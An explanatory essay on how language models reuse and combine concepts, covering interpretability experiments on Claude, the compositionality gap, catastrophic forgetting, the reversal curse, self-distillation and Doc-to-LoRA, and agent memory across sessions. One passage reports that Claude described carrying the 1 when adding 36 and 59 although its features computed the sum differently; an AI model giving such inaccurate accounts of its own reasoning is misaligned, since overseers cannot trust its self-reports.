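Talkie may have written its decoding program by using a concept of inverse operations, or it may have made a lucky change. To find out, someone would have to examine its activations as it wrote the program. Researchers who examined other models this way found concepts that a network uses in many different combinations. But models often fail to combine two facts they have learned unless they can write down the intermediate step.

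### Finding a concept in the activations

GPT-3 computes 12,288 numbers for each token at each layer. Researchers treat these numbers as a point in a 12,288-dimensional space and look for directions in that space that correspond to concepts.

As a simplified example, suppose a model's activations are just three numbers, (2, 1, 0), and the direction for "Texas" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, which measures how strongly "Texas" is present. An experimenter can remove "Texas" by subtracting twice its direction, which leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0), and then insert "California" by adding twice the "California" direction. The experimenter then runs the remaining layers on the altered activations and checks whether the output changes.

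This last step matters because activations can contain information that the network never uses, so detecting "Texas" in them doesn't show that the network is using it. If replacing "Texas" with "California" changes the answer to the one that fits California, the network was probably using that information.

Most artificial neurons respond to several unrelated things, so studying them one at a time is a poor way to find concepts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The substitute replaces the neurons with 30 million units called features, only a small share of which are active at any time. They labelled a feature by reading passages in which it was active. Some features respond to a particular word, others to something more abstract,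 such as a sentiment or a step in an argument.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas before answering. The model might do something similar, or it might have seen "Dallas" and "Austin" together so often that it can skip Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues traced how the features influenced each other. Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activated others that made the model more likely to name a capital city. Together, these led the model to answer "Austin". The researchers also found that the model used a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the two-step one.

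Because the substitute reproduces the original network imperfectly, the researchers then tested this explanation on the original. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. When the researchers instead suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model no longer answered with a capital.

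In the most direct test, the researchers ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. When they put these features in place of the "Texas" features while the model processed the original sentence, it answered "Sacramento". The prompt still said "Dallas", so a model that relied only on the shortcut would have kept answering "Austin". Swapping in the features for a place that wasn't an American state also worked, but sometimes required a stronger intervention.

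The experiment shows that a forward pass can combine two facts through an unstated third concept, but not how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those cases, they explain only a small part of what the network does. The method also takes as given which earlier tokens the network attends to, so it can't explain why the network attends to them.

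### One concept, many uses

To test whether a network has separate concepts of smallness for English, French and Chinese, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in each language. They identified 27 features in the parts of the computation that the languages seemed to share, and 20 of them were active for all three prompts. Only ten had enough influence to remain in the simplified diagrams for all three, so the overlap is large but incomplete.

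The researchers then replaced the features for "antonym" with the features for "synonym" from an English prompt. The model now gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. They could also replace "small" with "hot", or change the language of the answer without changing the rest of the computation. Replacing antonym with synonym required an unnaturally strong intervention, about four times the feature's usual activity, but the threshold was similar in all three languages.

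The first and last layers mostly contained features specific to one language, and the middle layers contained the shared ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, especially between English and Chinese, which use different scripts. This suggests that much of learning another language is attaching new words to concepts the model already has, as it would when learning the Kalamang word for "fish".

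The model also reuses an arithmetic feature in text that contains no written sum. When it adds 36 and 59, one feature responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a sum ending in 5. The same feature was active when the model had to predict an end time of minute 45 in a table of astronomical measurements that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. It also helped predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model seems to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, to get 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year became 1998.

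When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. But one group of its features had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. So a model's explanation of its own reasoning can't replace examining its activations.

Each of these diagrams follows a single prompt. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested whether many operations can use exactly the same representation of a concept. For every token in the vocabulary, they found the direction in the model's activations that, on average over 1,000 texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. The J-space is their name for the part of the activations made from a few of these directions.

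In one experiment, researchers replaced the direction for "France" with the direction for "China" while the model completed sentences about France's capital, language and continent. With this same change, the model gave the correct answer for China each time. The researchers tested 16 operations on countries, months, animals and number words. Swaps produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength.

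The results were mixed, with countries working best and number words working poorly. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, which suggests that the model was representing it in some other way. The method finds only concepts whose names are single tokens, and it can't show how the model relates several concepts to each other. For example, it can detect "spider", "legs" and "eight", but not that the spider has eight legs.

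Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token, except any for words the model was about to output. The models still wrote fluently and did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, but they did much worse on questions that required two facts. In its summary of the research, Anthropic calls this a loss of "higher-order cognitive functions", which is too broad a name for a mixed group of tasks that includes translation and recalling trivia.

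Most of this evidence comes from a company studying its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an article by an outside author, reproduces a small example on an open model, which is a useful check on the method but doesn't confirm the results for Claude.

### What counts as new

The concepts in these experiments (Texas, smallness, France and addition) were all in the training text, so the results show that a network can reuse concepts from pretraining and combine them in one pass. Byrnes accepts this, and his banana hat example depends on it. The experiments don't show whether a network can form a concept after training and then build others on it.

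A version of the experiment with France could test that claim. Researchers could put a linear algebra textbook in the prompt of a model trained without the subject, look for a direction that represents "eigenvector", and replace it with the direction for another new concept. If the model's answers to many different kinds of question changed accordingly, it would be using the new concept much as Claude uses "France". If each kind of question required a different change, the model might have only a separate method for each kind.

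The tools would need some adapting. Gurnee and colleagues calculate their directions from the finished weights and a sample of ordinary text, so their method could easily miss a concept that the model formed only while reading the prompt. Failure to find the concept would therefore be weak evidence that the model hadn't formed it.

### How many steps fit in one pass

Gurnee and colleagues watched Claude Opus 4.5 calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing down any steps. The J-space contained the intermediate results, 21 and 42, before the answer, 49. On a scale where the network's last layer is 100, the three numbers began to separate at around layer 71. First 21 became the strongest, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only near the end. A longer calculation would have had few layers left for its remaining steps, unless the network could have started earlier.

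They also tested 50 questions that required two facts, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the intended answer for 54 per cent of questions with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Changing the unspoken concept took effect earlier in the network than changing the answer directly, which indicates that the model worked out "spider" before the answer.

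These figures are success rates for the intervention. Before it, Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all such questions correctly. Models do much worse on other sets of questions, as researchers have known since GPT-3. Ofir Press and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3-family models questions that required combining two facts about celebrities or other encyclopedic subjects. The models could often supply both facts but still answered the combined question incorrectly. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap.

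*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap using two steps, f and g. For example, f might lead from a book to its author and g from an author to a birth year. The gap is the share of cases in which

x → f(x) is right, f(x) → g(f(x)) is right, and x → g(f(x)) is wrong

The study confirmed that newer models, including members of the Llama 3 family, also have a gap, and found it on a wider range of tasks.

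*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a small test of three models, with between 1 and 1.7 billion weights, on questions that required combining two facts. The models knew nearly every fact on its own, but they combined only 11 or 12 of the 20 pairs correctly on the first wording of each question. They often stopped after the first step, so a model asked for the capital of Hamlet's country might answer "Denmark".

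A model can also answer a multi-step question correctly without working through the steps. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that had often seen her name near "United States" could answer correctly without knowing her birth year or where the Games were held that year. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

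*ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three large models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nvidia's Nemotron, on much longer chains with written reasoning turned off. When the models had to recall the facts from memory, they answered 37 to 64 per cent of two-step questions correctly. On questions with four or more steps, they never scored above 12 per cent, although they knew every fact involved.

The models did far better when the prompt contained the facts. In this version, the people and places had invented names, and the prompt included 16 other chains to make guessing harder. All three models answered at least 94 per cent of questions with up to three steps correctly. At six steps, Kimi scored 29 per cent and the other two did no better than chance. With real names in the prompt, the models could also use their memory, and their scores at six steps rose to between 36 and 71 per cent. Perhaps they could skip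 steps because they already knew some of the connections, as a chess master recognises a familiar group of pieces at once.

The results for learning from a prompt are more encouraging than those for memory. A model can apparently follow several unfamiliar facts in a single pass, as long as it can look them up in the text. In another of *ImplicitHop*'s tests, however, the models had to navigate an artificial network of linked points. They could nearly always name a direct neighbour of the starting point, but named a point two links away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. The chains may have been easier because their questions specified which relation to follow at each step.

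Smaller models can also lack two-step reasoning entirely. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt gives three people's birth years and matches each of three other people to someone in the first group born in the same year. The model must then give the birth year of someone in the second group. The prompt contains all the information needed, and guessing among the three years would score 33.3 per cent. None of the models reliably beat that, even with 8 billion weights and a trillion training tokens. Changing the wording or the network's design didn't help much. The larger models in *ImplicitHop* clearly had an ability these lacked, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say whether it came from size, training data or later training.

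### Where the second step fails

When a model fails to combine facts from memory, it has often completed the first step, retrieving the concept that links them. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reviews evidence that signs of success at this step grow stronger as models get larger, while the second step hardly improves. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly describes cases in which the network retrieves the linking concept correctly but its higher layers don't use it.

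One explanation is the order of the layers. In the networks described in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, lower layers find the linking concept and upper layers use it to look up the second fact. Suppose a network has learned to retrieve Denmark's capital in its lower layers, because "Denmark" usually appears in the text. If the question mentions only Hamlet, "Denmark" may not become active until the middle layers. The computation has then already passed the layers that store the capital and can't return to them, so the network would need a second copy of the fact in a higher layer.

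Two remedies fit this explanation. One is a looped transformer, which repeats its layers and can use facts stored in the lower ones again on each pass. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* reports that these networks can handle longer chains than those in their training if they repeat their layers more times. The other remedy keeps the network's design and adds training examples that map each linking concept to itself. This encourages the network to represent "Denmark" the same way whether it has just read the word or worked it out. In a simplified experiment, networks trained this way could answer two-step questions even though their training included none.

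Writing down the step has a similar effect, because the word "Denmark" then enters the next pass at the first layer. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, the model lost much less of its ability to solve school mathematics problems if it could write out its working. So the compositionality gap limits what a model can do in one pass, but the model can avoid much of this limit by writing out its reasoning. Byrnes objects that some concepts can't be broken into written steps so easily.

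### Combining facts learned after pretraining

Denmark and its capital appear together in many documents. To study facts that don't already appear together, Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts (*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, 2024). The models therefore could not have memorised the answer that comes from combining them.

Suppose a model learns two invented facts separately in fine-tuning, that Marta is married to Tomas and that Tomas was born in Oslo. It can answer a question about either fact, and it can usually work out where Marta's husband was born if it reasons in writing. But Balesni, Korbak and Evans found that models failed to combine two such facts when they had to answer without writing out the steps. They sometimes succeeded when only one fact was invented. For instance, a model that had learned that Marta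 was born in Denmark might be able to name the capital of her native country.

This pattern resembles the difference between adding to old knowledge and building on new knowledge. The fact about Marta connects to what the model learned about Denmark in pretraining, whereas the fact about Tomas connects only to another recently added fact. Byrnes considers changing the weights necessary for real learning, but here it wasn't enough to let the model combine two new facts in a single pass.

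But a fact about someone's birthplace isn't a concept, and people don't learn who someone is the way the model learned about Tomas, from one isolated statement repeated in training. Denmark appears in thousands of facts, sometimes as the subject and sometimes as the answer. The model might be able to use Tomas just as easily if it learned more about him, or if its training included some questions that required combining facts. Fine-tuned facts are also subject to the reversal curse, in which a model that learns a fact in one direction can't recall it in the other. The experiment is from 2024, so its results may not hold for current models.

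### Training a network to recombine

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks couldn't explain why people combine concepts so systematically. For example, anyone who understands "Mary loves John" can also understand "John loves Mary". Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested a network on this ability in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023).

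In one study, people were given a made-up language whose words stood for coloured circles or for ways of arranging them. If "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means doing something three times, "dax fep" means three red circles. People saw example instructions with the correct circles, and then had to carry out new ones. They got about 80 per cent right. Some of their mistakes were systematic, such as assuming that each word stood for exactly one circle or that the circles always followed the order of the words.

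Lake and Baroni then trained a small transformer on a long series of similar tasks. The meanings of the words changed from one task to the next, so the network had to work them out from the examples in its prompt rather than store them in its weights. After this training, it did about as well as people on the test, and the version trained to reproduce human biases made mistakes similar to theirs.

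The result counters the strongest form of Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection, since an ordinary transformer learned to combine unfamiliar words systematically. It is weaker evidence about GPT-3, which learned from ordinary text, whereas Lake and Baroni trained their network on the skill they tested. People also practise that skill by using language all their lives, so special training doesn't make the network's ability any less real.

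The network failed further tests that required longer outputs or more complicated sentence structures than it had practised. People also make mistakes with long instructions, but they can usually see how to extend a rule such as "three times" to a longer sequence. The word meanings were also only modestly new, because each word referred to a colour or a simple arrangement. Every task started with new meanings, so the network never had to remember what "fep" meant and use it to define words in the next language.

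## Writing new knowledge into the weights

Lake and Baroni's network lost its made-up words at the end of every task. A network can keep a word and later use it to define others only if its weights change. Developers change them by fine-tuning, and a few hundred adjustments can be enough to store new facts. But those adjustments can damage older knowledge, and the network may store a fact in a form that is useful for little except repeating it.

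### How new learning damages old learning

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting, which they called catastrophic interference. A network loses the ability to do an earlier task while learning a new one because both tasks use the same weights.

Learning a new task can make a network worse at an old one, even in a tiny network that predicts the price of lunch. The network has one weight for soup and one for bread, and adds up the weights of whatever is on the tray. Both weights start at zero. It first learns that soup with bread costs £4. Both weights contribute to the error, so training raises them equally, to 2 each. It then learns that soup alone costs £3. Bread isn't on the tray this time, so training changes only the soup weight, from 2 to 3. The network now prices soup alone correctly, but it predicts £5 for soup with bread instead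 of £4.

Weights of 3 for soup and 1 for bread would fit both prices. The network will reach them if the tasks alternate, because each round of practice halves the remaining error in the bread weight. McClelland and colleagues think the hippocampus gives the neocortex this kind of mixed practice. Developers can also mix old material into fine-tuning, but going through all 15 trillion tokens again to add one fact would be impractical.

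The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen points out in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that networks often forget less of an earlier task than their scores suggest. Several studies found that the inner layers still held information about the earlier task and that most of the interference was in the last layers, which turn that information into an answer. Retraining only those layers restored performance on the task fairly easily.

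Loss of plasticity is the opposite problem, in which earlier learning makes later learning harder. Dohare and colleagues, including Richard Sutton, described it in *Nature* in 2024. It can happen, for example, in networks whose units output zero whenever their input is negative. If training changes a unit's weights so much that its input is negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the loss, so training stops adjusting them, and the network has one fewer unit to learn with.

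A network could lose plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks, and still remember every old one. It could also forget old tasks while learning new ones easily. Lampinen reports that common techniques, such as keeping activations within a standard range and shrinking the weights slightly during training, substantially reduce loss of plasticity. Some researchers also think the loss comes partly from experiments that switch abruptly between tasks, which seldom happens in real environments.

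### Facts that work in only one direction

Someone who reads that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time* (both are invented) can name her when later asked who directed it. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned on sentences like this often couldn't answer such questions, and called the problem the reversal curse. Training on the sentence makes the model more likely to produce the description after the name, but not the name after the description.

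The models in that study are now old, but it raised the question of whether the failure came from the network or from the way it had learned the fact. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave a model the same material in its context and through fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 3,600 sentences about invented celebrities, then had it choose among four names for each description. It got almost none right, though guessing would have scored 25 per cent. It kept choosing names that had followed descriptions in its training, which the correct names never had.

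When all the sentences were in the prompt instead, the model's score was nearly perfect. So the model could reverse a fact in its prompt, but not one stored only in its weights.

Next, the researchers built a larger set of connected facts. They took 110 real categories of animals and objects and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense, so that dogs became "gruds", mammals "abmes" and warm-blooded "rony". They wrote 2,200 short articles about this world. A model might be given the facts that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, and then have to infer that gruds are rony.

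Learning from the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning, even though the prompt held only about an eighth of the articles, many of which repeated each other. The advantage was clearest for reversals and for conclusions that combined two facts. But this time the fine-tuned model reversed some facts correctly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other sentences about the same animals gave it another way to reach the answer. This fits the idea that a model could make better use of a new fact, such as Tomas's birthplace, if it learned more about the person.

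Neither approach worked well for categories when the articles said only which larger category they belonged to. People infer other properties from this kind of fact all the time. A child who hears that a quokka is a mammal can guess that it is warm-blooded and has fur. In the nonsense world, the larger category was also new to the model, so this was a small test of building one new concept on another.

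As a remedy, the researchers also tried having a model work out the consequences of the material before fine-tuning. In one version, the model rephrased and reversed each sentence. In another, it had all the articles in its prompt and wrote down what followed from combining one with the rest. Fine-tuning on the original material plus these inferences raised the score on the celebrity test to about the level reached by putting the material in the prompt. In the nonsense world, it often did better than that.

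This is like a student working through the implications of a chapter and remembering them along with the text. The extra computing happens once, before the model is used. But in the experiment, the model learned all the new facts, which depended on each other, in a single round. There was no second round with facts that relied on the first set.

### A model that teaches itself

If a model can do more with material in its prompt than with material in its weights, it might be able to train itself to match the outputs it gives when the material is in its prompt. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, a January 2026 paper by Idan Shenfeld and three colleagues, describes a way to do this. Distillation means training one network, the student, to match the outputs of another, the teacher. Here both are versions of the same model, and only the teacher sees a demonstration of how to answer.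 Each round of training goes as follows.

1. The student sees a question without the demonstration and writes an answer.
2. The teacher sees the question, the demonstration and an instruction to give an answer of its own.
3. At each token of the student's answer, the program calculates the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to every possible next token.
4. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
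5. The teacher's weights move a little towards the student's, so the teacher also improves.

At each token, the program tries to reduce

loss = Σ p_student × log₂ (p_student / p_teacher)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, and that the student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2, or 1.2 bits. It falls to zero when the two agree.

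In self-distillation, the student writes its own answers during training because it will have to do so afterwards, and the teacher responds to the mistakes it makes. In ordinary fine-tuning, a network practises on an expert's text, so it never learns how to continue after one of its own mistakes. A student trained on text written by the teacher did better than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning but worse than one trained with full self-distillation.

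The method also needs a good teacher. On a test of choosing the right software command, a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights solved 42 per cent of the problems alone and all of them with demonstrations. The perfect score was expected, since each demonstration showed how to solve that problem. But the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's answers and found sound reasoning in all of them, so it wasn't just copying. The teacher's probabilities were about half as far from the original model's as those of a model trained by ordinary fine-tuning, so matching the teacher disturbs less of what the model already knows.

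To test skills, the researchers trained one model on three tasks in turn, including tool use and medical questions. With self-distillation, the model learned all three without serious forgetting, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning it began to lose each skill once training on the next one started. But the skills had little to do with each other, so the model could have learned the third just as well without the first.

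The knowledge experiment used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended. Some questions were directly about an event, while others were indirect, such as which countries had needed international humanitarian aid that year. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| How the model got the information | Direct questions, every detail right | Direct questions, nothing false | Indirect questions |
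|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token training on the articles | 9 | 37 | 7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 100 | 98 |
| The right article in the prompt | 91 | 100 | 100 |

The first row shows that next-token prediction, the method used to train GPT-3, works poorly with a small amount of text. The articles came to about 200,000 tokens, and training on them this way taught the model very little that it could use in an answer. Self-distillation did nearly as well as having the article in the prompt, and its score on indirect questions suggests that the model could use what it had stored in more than one way.

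However, the model learned from more than the article. The teacher was also given a correct answer to each question, and when it had only the article, the student's score for getting every detail right fell from 89 to 75 per cent. A person or another model has to prepare those questions and answers. The test also had only one round, and its facts combined familiar concepts such as earthquakes, countries and aid.

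Self-distillation works better with larger models because they learn more from the demonstrations. On science questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a model of 3 billion weights, but four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion. It took about two and a half times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. The student model also learned odd habits, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text" when it had been given no text. A more serious limitation is that the method is worse at changing how a model works than at adding to what it does. For example, it had trouble teaching a model that normally answers directly to write out its reasoning first.

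A follow-up, *iSDFT* (2026), points out that the original method treats the teacher's answer as the complete solution and pulls the student all the way towards it. The paper calls this a "maximum-plasticity choice", meaning one that favours learning new material over protecting the old.

### From a document to a weight change

Self-distillation needs a new training run for each set of material. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to predict the result of such a run. This network takes the activations that a document produces in a language model and, in less than a second, outputs a change to the model's weights. The model can then answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt.

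The change takes the form of an adapter, a pair of thin tables of numbers that the software multiplies together and adds to the existing weights. Storing the two thin tables takes far less space than storing the large table they produce. In GPT-3, the weights that shrink each token's list from 49,152 numbers to 12,288 form a table of about 604 million numbers. An adapter like those in *Doc-to-LoRA*, with thin tables eight numbers wide, would need only 8 × (49,152 + 12,288), or about 492,000. That is enough to record some new information but far too little to rewrite the whole layer.

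In one test, the researchers hid a sentence such as "The special magic number is 0042" in a long stretch of irrelevant text. The language model, a small one from Google, could take in about 8,000 tokens at once. With an adapter, it could recall the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens, though the second network had trained on texts of no more than 256 tokens. On a standard set of questions about short passages, the model's score with an adapter was 82.5 per cent of its score with the passage in its prompt.

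Each of these tests involved a single round of learning. The way the system handles long documents would also cause problems with a textbook. It cuts the text into pieces, makes an adapter for each piece separately and then joins the adapters, so the language model processes chapter two without the changes that chapter one produced. This makes no difference when the task is to find a number, but a student who had forgotten chapter one would struggle to understand chapter two.

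*Internalizer* (2026) applies the same idea to DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. After absorbing a document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model was given the correct text up to each point, and its top guess for the next token was right 84.9 per cent of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than without the adapter. This measures how well the model remembers a document's wording, which doesn't require understanding, just as people can memorise a poem in a language they don't speak. The researchers describe the system as a starting point and have not yet tested it on real tasks.

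### New subjects and changing facts

Most of these tests measure whether a model can learn something new without losing anything else. But some knowledge goes out of date. Someone who studies finance after biology should remember both, while someone who hears that a town has elected a new mayor should stop naming the old one. Harrington and colleagues distinguished these two kinds of change and tested eight methods on both, starting from Qwen3-8B in all but the web tasks described below.

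Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, improve the instructions or tips in the prompt without changing the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning and a version of self-distillation train on correct answers. GRPO and SDPO have the model write several answers and train it to favour the better ones. The last two methods compress information. Cartridges stores a text as a block of keys and values for attention, while In-place TTT adjusts some weights as the model reads an input and resets them afterwards.

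| What the model had to learn | Stages | Methods that did best | Did later stages build on earlier ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, then finance, then biology | 3 | Self-distillation | No |
| Facts that changed in Wikipedia | 3 | GRPO, among those that train the weights | No |
| Whether shares rise after a company report | 6 | Self-distillation, Cartridges | Only through weak patterns shared between years |
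| Linked actions in web applications | Up to 10 | Both methods tested | Yes, but the weights didn't change between steps |

On the three subjects, only self-distillation finished with every score at or above its starting level. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40 points, then lost nearly all of the gain when it moved on to biology. The compression methods hardly learned the new subjects.

The results were nearly the opposite for facts that had changed. For each of three periods between November 2025 and February 2026, the researchers trained the model on 500 facts that had changed in Wikipedia and tested it on facts that had stayed the same. GEPA learned the most changes but did worse on the unchanged facts. Self-distillation did badly on both, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GRPO improved slightly on the changed facts without lowering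 its score on the unchanged ones.

Harrington and colleagues then repeated this test with partial credit for nearly right answers and with cleaner data, because many of the original "changes" were only formatting edits. Self-distillation no longer damaged the unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones either. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 in the last period, compared with 0.17 for SDPO's untrained starting point. So the evidence that self-distillation struggles to replace old facts is stronger than the evidence that it corrupts others.

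Their version of self-distillation also differed from the original. Its teacher was the model from the end of the previous stage, which held the student closer to its old answers. This could easily make facts harder to change, so the original method might do better. In the disaster experiment, the original method only had to add facts, not replace them.

The test on company reports ran for six stages, one for each year from 2015 to 2020. The model read each report and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. After training on the later years, the model trained with self-distillation was right about 62 per cent of the time on years it hadn't yet trained on, while staying at about 50 per cent on past years. With only 50 test reports for each year, guessing would score at least 62 per cent on a single year about 6 per cent of the time, so this is only weak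 evidence of useful learning across years.

Only the web tasks required each step to use the result of the one before. For example, an agent might have to create a label in Gmail, rename it and attach it to a message. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B never completed a three-step chain. After fine-tuning on a larger model's successful attempts, it completed 40 per cent of three-step chains and 6.7 per cent of ten-step chains. Long chains are hard partly because every step has to succeed. An agent that got 90 per cent of steps right would finish only about 35 per cent of ten-step chains.

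Only the Gmail label and the record of earlier actions in the prompt carried over from one step to the next. The model's training had finished before the chain began. The model was using things it had just made, which doesn't require forming a new concept.

### Remembering more and understanding more

Lampinen thinks that research on continual learning spent too long on the wrong problems. He argues that scale and pretraining have greatly reduced both catastrophic forgetting and loss of plasticity, though they haven't eliminated them. Developers train language models in several stages on very different material, which he says wouldn't work if each stage wiped out the last. In a wide network, different tasks tend to change different weights, so learning one interferes less with the others. He considers cumulative learning unsolved. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns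 the next one faster and may come to understand the earlier ones better. Language models have also learned a huge number of tasks, yet they don't learn a new subject as efficiently as that experience would suggest.

The argument from training stages is good, but developers plan those stages carefully, and there are only a few. A model that updated itself every day for years would go through thousands, and nobody would check most of them. Ordinary fine-tuning still caused substantial forgetting in the 2026 experiments, though these used models much smaller than the leading ones. Lampinen is probably right about which problem is harder, but forgetting, the easier one, could return in a system that learned for as long as a person does.

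He sees two ways forward. One is to combine existing methods, so that a model writes down its inferences, retrieves them when it needs them and eventually trains them into its weights. The other is to remove the sharp division between the prompt and the weights, since memory in the brain operates on every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime. He notes that a machine may not need continual learning to be useful. A model that learns a new branch of mathematics less efficiently than a mathematician could still discover something in it.

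Byrnes has a more basic objection. When a reader of his 2026 essay cited *Doc-to-LoRA* as a sign of progress, he replied that such ideas were cool but weren't what he meant by real continual learning. He means developing new ways of understanding, as a person does over weeks of studying linear algebra. Methods like *Doc-to-LoRA* start with whatever the model understands of a text in its prompt. If the model doesn't understand the text, storing it in the weights will only help the model remember it.

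The reader answered that the objection wasn't really about continual learning. If a frozen model can understand new material, it only lacks a way to retain it. If it can't, updating the weights won't help, and the dispute is about whether such models understand anything new at all. This is a useful distinction, but it treats understanding as all-or-nothing. By Byrnes's own argument about layers, a model might understand the first few concepts in a textbook but run out of layers for later ones.

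Training could then help by storing those first concepts. In the earlier example with invented figures, GPT-3 ran out of layers after three concepts that took 30 each. Suppose that training on these concepts let the model recognise the third in five layers. It would then have 91 left for learning further concepts, and more training could store those too, so that each round built on the concepts stored before it.

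Errors could still build up and make the process fail, because the teacher in each round would be a product of all the earlier rounds. As a crude illustration, suppose each round preserved 98 per cent of what later rounds needed, matching self-distillation's score on indirect questions. After ten rounds, about 82 per cent would be left. At 82.5 per cent a round, the relative score for *Doc-to-LoRA*, only about 15 per cent would be left. Real losses needn't multiply like this, because later material often corrects a misunderstanding. But a misunderstanding about matrices could also spoil everything that depended on it.

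Researchers could test whether rounds of learning build on each other by adapting Byrnes's textbook experiment. They would teach the model one chapter, train what it learned into its weights, and remove the chapter from the prompt before starting the next. They could compare this model with one that had the whole book in its prompt and one that had spent the earlier rounds on an unrelated subject. If the first model needed fewer examples to learn chapter ten than the other two, its earlier learning would be helping it learn later chapters.

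## What deployed systems show about accumulating knowledge

Companies already give models with fixed weights work that goes on for weeks, so they have had to find ways to carry knowledge between sessions. Some rely on longer context windows, while others save notes or code for the model to use later. Every few months, developers also release a newly trained model. These methods show how much a system can learn while its weights stay the same, and where it loses what it has learned, although nobody designed them to test cumulative concept learning.

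### From Monday to Friday

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that can operate other software, to pay its suppliers. On Monday an invoice from a supplier called Brandt gives the due date as 04/05. The agent reads this as 5 April and pays a month early. An accountant points out that Brandt writes the day first, so payment was due on 4 May. On Friday another Brandt invoice arrives, due on 06/05.

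The company could leave Monday's conversation open, which would keep the accountant's exact words in the context window for the agent to read on Friday. But the window can fill up before then. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay arguing that models can manage without updating their weights at work, gives the example of a 1-million-token window and tasks that take 500,000 tokens each. A third task would leave no room for Monday's. When the window fills, the software usually has the model write a summary and continue from that. If the summary mentions a corrected payment date but not the supplier, the agent won't know which supplier the correction applies to.

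The agent can also write notes before the conversation ends. The essay describes short memories, which the software puts into every new window, and longer documentation, which stays on disk until the model looks it up. "Brandt writes the day first" would be a good memory. "Be careful with dates" would be too vague to help, and "European suppliers write the day first" might be wrong about the next supplier. To write a useful note, the model has to work out which things it knows only from the conversation and guess how a fresh copy of itself will read them. The essay attributes the poor quality of early memory features to this difficulty. Models can also misuse a good note. According to the essay, Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up irrelevant ones. If the agent puts the lesson in the documentation instead, it may never look there on Friday, because 06/05 doesn't look wrong.

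The agent could instead save a short program that reads Brandt's dates correctly. A program does the same thing every time, so the agent can't misinterpret it as it might a note. But on Friday the agent still has to find the program, recognise that it applies, and use it instead of writing a new one.

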